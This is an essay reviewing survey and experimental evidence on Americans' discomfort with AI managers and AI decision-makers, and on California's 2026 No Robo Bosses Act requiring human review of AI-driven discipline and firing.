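An AI may also seem threatening because it acts on its own. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 2,702 US adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Participants read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and switched from doing calculations to reading about wind. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be.

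Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, while sentience did so in only one of three. The effects of autonomy were small, at 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.11 in the largest. Sentience had about the same effect as autonomy (0.32) when the researchers tested each separately, so the difference between them comes from the two experiments that varied both. Autonomy didn't increase support for bans on advanced AI in any experiment.

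The 2019 survey described AI as autonomous to every respondent, which may have lowered all the ratings slightly. If autonomy's effect on perceived harm carried over fully to comfort, it would lower ratings by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on the survey's five-point scale, too little to account for most of the discomfort with AI in power. Autonomy may matter more when an AI has authority, but these experiments don't show whether it does, because Corion, the AI in them, had a boss and no power over anyone. Better AI is unlikely to remove the objection to autonomy, because more capable agents can usually do more without human help.

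Some objections depend on the rules around an AI as much as on the AI itself. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), 587 US adults judged 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together explained over 90% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. These qualities may not all be causes, since people who dislike a use for some other reason may also call it risky or unnatural. The list is still useful for separating possible remedies. Engineers can reduce risks and increase benefits but can do little for someone who finds an AI priest unnatural. Accountability depends largely on whether employers and the law keep a person answerable for what an AI does. When an AI only advises, a person still answers for the decision, which may partly explain why so many people prefer that arrangement.

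## Polls and experiments since 2019, and public demand for rules

Since 2019, pollsters have asked Americans more concrete questions about AI managers. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by dialling random phone numbers. It asked whether they would be willing to have a job where their direct supervisor was "an AI program that assigned your tasks and set your schedule." Fifteen percent were willing and 80% were unwilling, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

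| Group | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15% | 80% |
| Men | 15% | 80% |
| Women | 14% | 81% |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 18% | 82% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 19% | 76% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 12% | 83% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 13% | 80% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 7% | 78% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 20% | 75% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 11% | 84% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 12% | 85% |
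| Over $200,000 | 13% | 85% |

Men and women answered almost identically, which fits the very small gender gap in comfort with AI in roles of power in the 2019 survey. Younger people were somewhat more willing than older ones, although at least three-quarters of every generation were unwilling. People in households with incomes under $50,000 were the most willing group, perhaps because people in low-paid jobs have had worse human bosses or are less able to turn a job down.

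### Has opposition grown?

At least 70% of respondents in the 2019 survey were uncomfortable with an AI manager. Comparing this figure with Quinnipiac's doesn't show that opposition has grown since then, because the two surveys asked different questions. In 2019, people rated their comfort on a five-point scale and could choose the middle if they had no firm view. Quinnipiac offered only "willing" and "unwilling", which pushes undecided people to one side. Someone could also be uncomfortable with an AI manager and still take the job. The samples differed too, since the 2019 respondents were paid volunteers who answered online.

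Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of change. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 50% in June 2025 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%. None of these questions was about AI bosses, but the answers show that opinions of AI can get worse while more people use it.

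Inexperience with AI may explain some of the low ratings in 2019. By March 2026, only 27% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had never used AI tools, yet four in five refused an AI supervisor, so inexperience with AI in general no longer explains this reluctance well. Inexperience with AI supervisors still might, since presumably few people have knowingly worked for one.

### Which parts of the job people would hand over

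People object to some parts of a manager's job much more than others. In late June 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,126 adult citizens from its panel of online volunteers. Among those with jobs, these shares would "definitely" not let AI do the following:

- decide whether they or a co-worker is laid off: 61%
- decide whether they get a raise or promotion: 49%
- monitor their productivity and report to their manager: 43%
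- evaluate their performance: 42%
- assign their daily tasks and set their schedule: 31%

The order roughly follows how much damage a bad decision could do. An employer can correct a bad schedule the next week, but a laid-off worker loses their income. Outside work, 65% of Americans would definitely not let AI fly their passenger plane without human oversight, even though a pilot is not the passengers' boss. The decline in comfort from assistant to country leader in 2019 may therefore reflect the far greater harm a leader can do, as well as the leader's higher rank.

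The 31% for tasks and schedules looks surprisingly low, because 80% refused Quinnipiac's AI supervisor, which did the same things. Much of the gap must come from the answer choices, since YouGov's figure leaves out people who would "probably" refuse. YouGov's online volunteers may also be more at ease with AI than people who answer a pollster's phone call. The label probably matters too. Many people can imagine scheduling software under a human manager, but "direct supervisor" suggests that no human is in charge.

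### Advice and final decisions

The people who commented on the 2019 survey often wanted AI to advise and humans to decide. In later polls, very few people wanted AI to decide alone, but many didn't want its advice either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, which used a quota sample like the one in 2019. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. 34% would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole.

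AI's help was far more welcome in reading medical scans, according to a Quinnipiac poll. If an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at this task, 81% would want to rely on both together, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thinks this shows a lack of trust in AI. It may, but the question compared the AI only with a human working alone, so people could have chosen both because they expected the combination to be the most accurate. The 14% who chose the human alone are better evidence of resistance to AI, because they would accept less accurate results to avoid it.

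People may have been more open to AI for scans than for hiring because Quinnipiac had told them the scan-reading tool was accurate. Doctors can also often check later whether a scan was read correctly, while employers rarely find out whether a rejected applicant would have done better.

In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues asked 5,023 adults from a panel recruited at random addresses how big a role AI should play in ten areas. Their results included the following:

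| Area | At least a small role | No role |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% | 36% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 33% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% | 60% |

Three in five Americans wanted AI to play no part in governing, a much broader objection than discomfort with an AI as leader of the country. Even more, 73%, wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith in God. A spiritual adviser can't force anyone to do anything, so, as in 2019, power didn't explain all of the resistance. Mental health support, the area closest to the therapist in the 2019 survey, again fell between the accepted and rejected roles.

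### Does experience change people's minds?

Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, gave people a few minutes' experience of an AI manager. In the first of two experiments, 1,157 online participants rated AI managers on six measures, including fairness, competence and their own willingness to work with one. They then worked together on a visual puzzle to identify a robber. They believed an AI manager would judge their performance and choose the "best player", who received £0.50 on top of the £1.50 fee, but the choice was random and about a third of them won. Participants then rated the manager again.

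Winning had the largest effect on all six ratings. The published test statistics imply that winners rated the manager about half a standard deviation higher than losers on fairness, and 0.6 standard deviations higher on willingness to work with it. On average, winners' ratings rose, while losers came to see the manager as less fair, competent and trustworthy. Effects were similar in size in the second experiment, in which 1,348 people saw the manager as a face instead of reading a description.

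Experience changed people's attitudes, but the direction depended on whether they had benefited. If an AI manager handed out scarce promotions, the people who missed out might like AI managers less than before. The experiments didn't include a human manager, and people probably judge human bosses in much the same way. The experiments also measured reactions to a small bonus within minutes, so they can't show how people would feel after months of working for an AI.

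Workers who often use AI are much more open to being managed by it. In YouGov's survey, 69% of those who used AI tools at least daily would definitely or probably let AI assign their tasks and set their schedule, compared with 14% of those who never used them. For performance evaluations, the figures were 59% and 8%. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so these gaps don't show that using AI makes people accept it as a boss.

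Other results suggest that using AI does little by itself to change attitudes toward it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were slightly less willing to have an AI supervisor (11% against 16%), but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Rutgers found that 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults.

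### The "automation divide"

In *AI as a boss?*, Mays and colleagues warn of a possible "automation divide", in which people who avoid AI could miss its benefits, much as unequal internet access led to unequal opportunities. They think people who avoid AI may differ from others in age, gender and how much control they feel they have. They call for research on which areas people consider suitable for AI decisions and on who gains or loses from them, but they don't propose any particular rule.

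By 2026, AI use at work differed greatly by household income. Quinnipiac found that 62% of workers in households with incomes over $200,000 used AI at work, compared with 11% of workers in households under $50,000. The kind of work people do seems a likelier main reason than reluctance, because adults in the poorer households were the most willing to have an AI supervisor.

The idea that people miss out by avoiding AI also fits an assistant better than a boss. Employees can often choose not to use an AI assistant, but they can't ignore a system that schedules or disciplines them. When AI is in charge, the people at a disadvantage may be those who can't avoid it.

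### Public demand for rules, and a new law

Most Americans want stricter rules on AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it, up from 69% a year earlier. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. An even larger share, 76%, said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

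Quinnipiac found that 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little, whereas Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. With a Republican president in office, people answering the Quinnipiac question may also have been judging his administration. The Rutgers question is therefore probably a better measure of whether people want rules, and the parties differed little on it.

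On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on AI at work, including limits on its use in firing, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Those limits are in the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Before the signing, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, said the act would be the first law of its kind in the United States.

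CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide to the bill that the legislature sent to Newsom, explains how it works:

- Employers may not discipline or fire anyone solely on the basis of an automated system, a term that covers statistical tools as well as AI.
- If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate its output. The employer can't use output that the reviewer is unable to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
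- The employer must tell the worker that it relied mainly on the system and that a human reviewed the result. It must also name a person to contact.
- The worker can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.
- A violation can bring a $500 penalty, and the state's labour commissioner can seek remedies such as giving the worker their job back.

In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he objected to "overly broad restrictions" and to requiring notice even for harmless tools. The new law requires human review only for discipline and firing. State rules against discrimination by automated employment systems have applied since October 2025, but they don't guarantee that a human decides whom to hire. In YouGov's survey, 55% of Americans said they would definitely not let AI decide whether to hire them without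 human review.

Another of the new laws keeps licensed health workers as the decision makers in clinical settings (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). This broadly matches the views of the 81% who wanted a human involved in reading scans alongside an AI.

Public opinion was part of the politics behind these laws. Unions had tied their support for a possible Newsom presidential campaign to nine AI bills, and he signed seven (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said he was "catching up with the overwhelming sentiment of the American people on AI." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947* (2026), instead begins with the hazards of automated decisions that lack proper oversight.

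### Should rules follow public comfort?

Public comfort deserves more weight when people can't opt out. Someone who dislikes having an AI manager may have to leave their job to avoid one. In the Pew survey, 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control. Discomfort can also reflect a sensible concern that an accuracy test wouldn't measure, such as wanting a person to be accountable for the decision.

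Comfort is a poor measure of safety because it can be too high as well as too low. Americans were much more willing to let AI help identify crime suspects than help select jurors, even though a mistake about a suspect could put an innocent person in jail. Many people also know little about the technology they are judging. When Rutgers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

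Comfort also doesn't measure fairness. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, winners considered the AI manager fairer than losers did, although it had chosen at random. In the first experiment, losers who had read that the manager was a strong problem solver gave slightly higher ratings on all six measures, including fairness, than losers who had read that it had difficulty with complex problems. An employer could likewise make an arbitrary system more acceptable by describing it favorably, without improving its decisions.

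A requirement for human review could have a similar effect. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post about the California law, argues that a person who only approves a machine's output hasn't really made a decision. It cites a 2018 letter in which an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system automatically generated warnings and terminations for warehouse workers. Amazon denied firing people automatically and said supervisors could override the system.

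How much the California law improves on such an arrangement depends partly on what the reviewer must check. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) tells employers that the reviewer must use information from outside the system. But CDF Labor Law, whose account is more detailed, explains that the reviewer may use either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information. If so, a supervisor could approve a firing after looking only at the productivity figures the system had already used. That might reassure people who want a human to make the final call, but it wouldn't catch errors in the figures. The worker's right to a description of the data may be more useful, because the worker is often best placed to notice a mistake.

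Public discomfort is a good reason to tell people when AI is judging them and to keep a human answerable for the result. To find out whether the system is accurate and fair, regulators would need to compare its decisions with those of human managers. If AI made fewer mistakes and treated people more fairly, the safety argument for human review would weaken. Many workers might still object to an AI deciding whether to fire them, and lawmakers would then have to decide whether that objection was enough to justify requiring human review.
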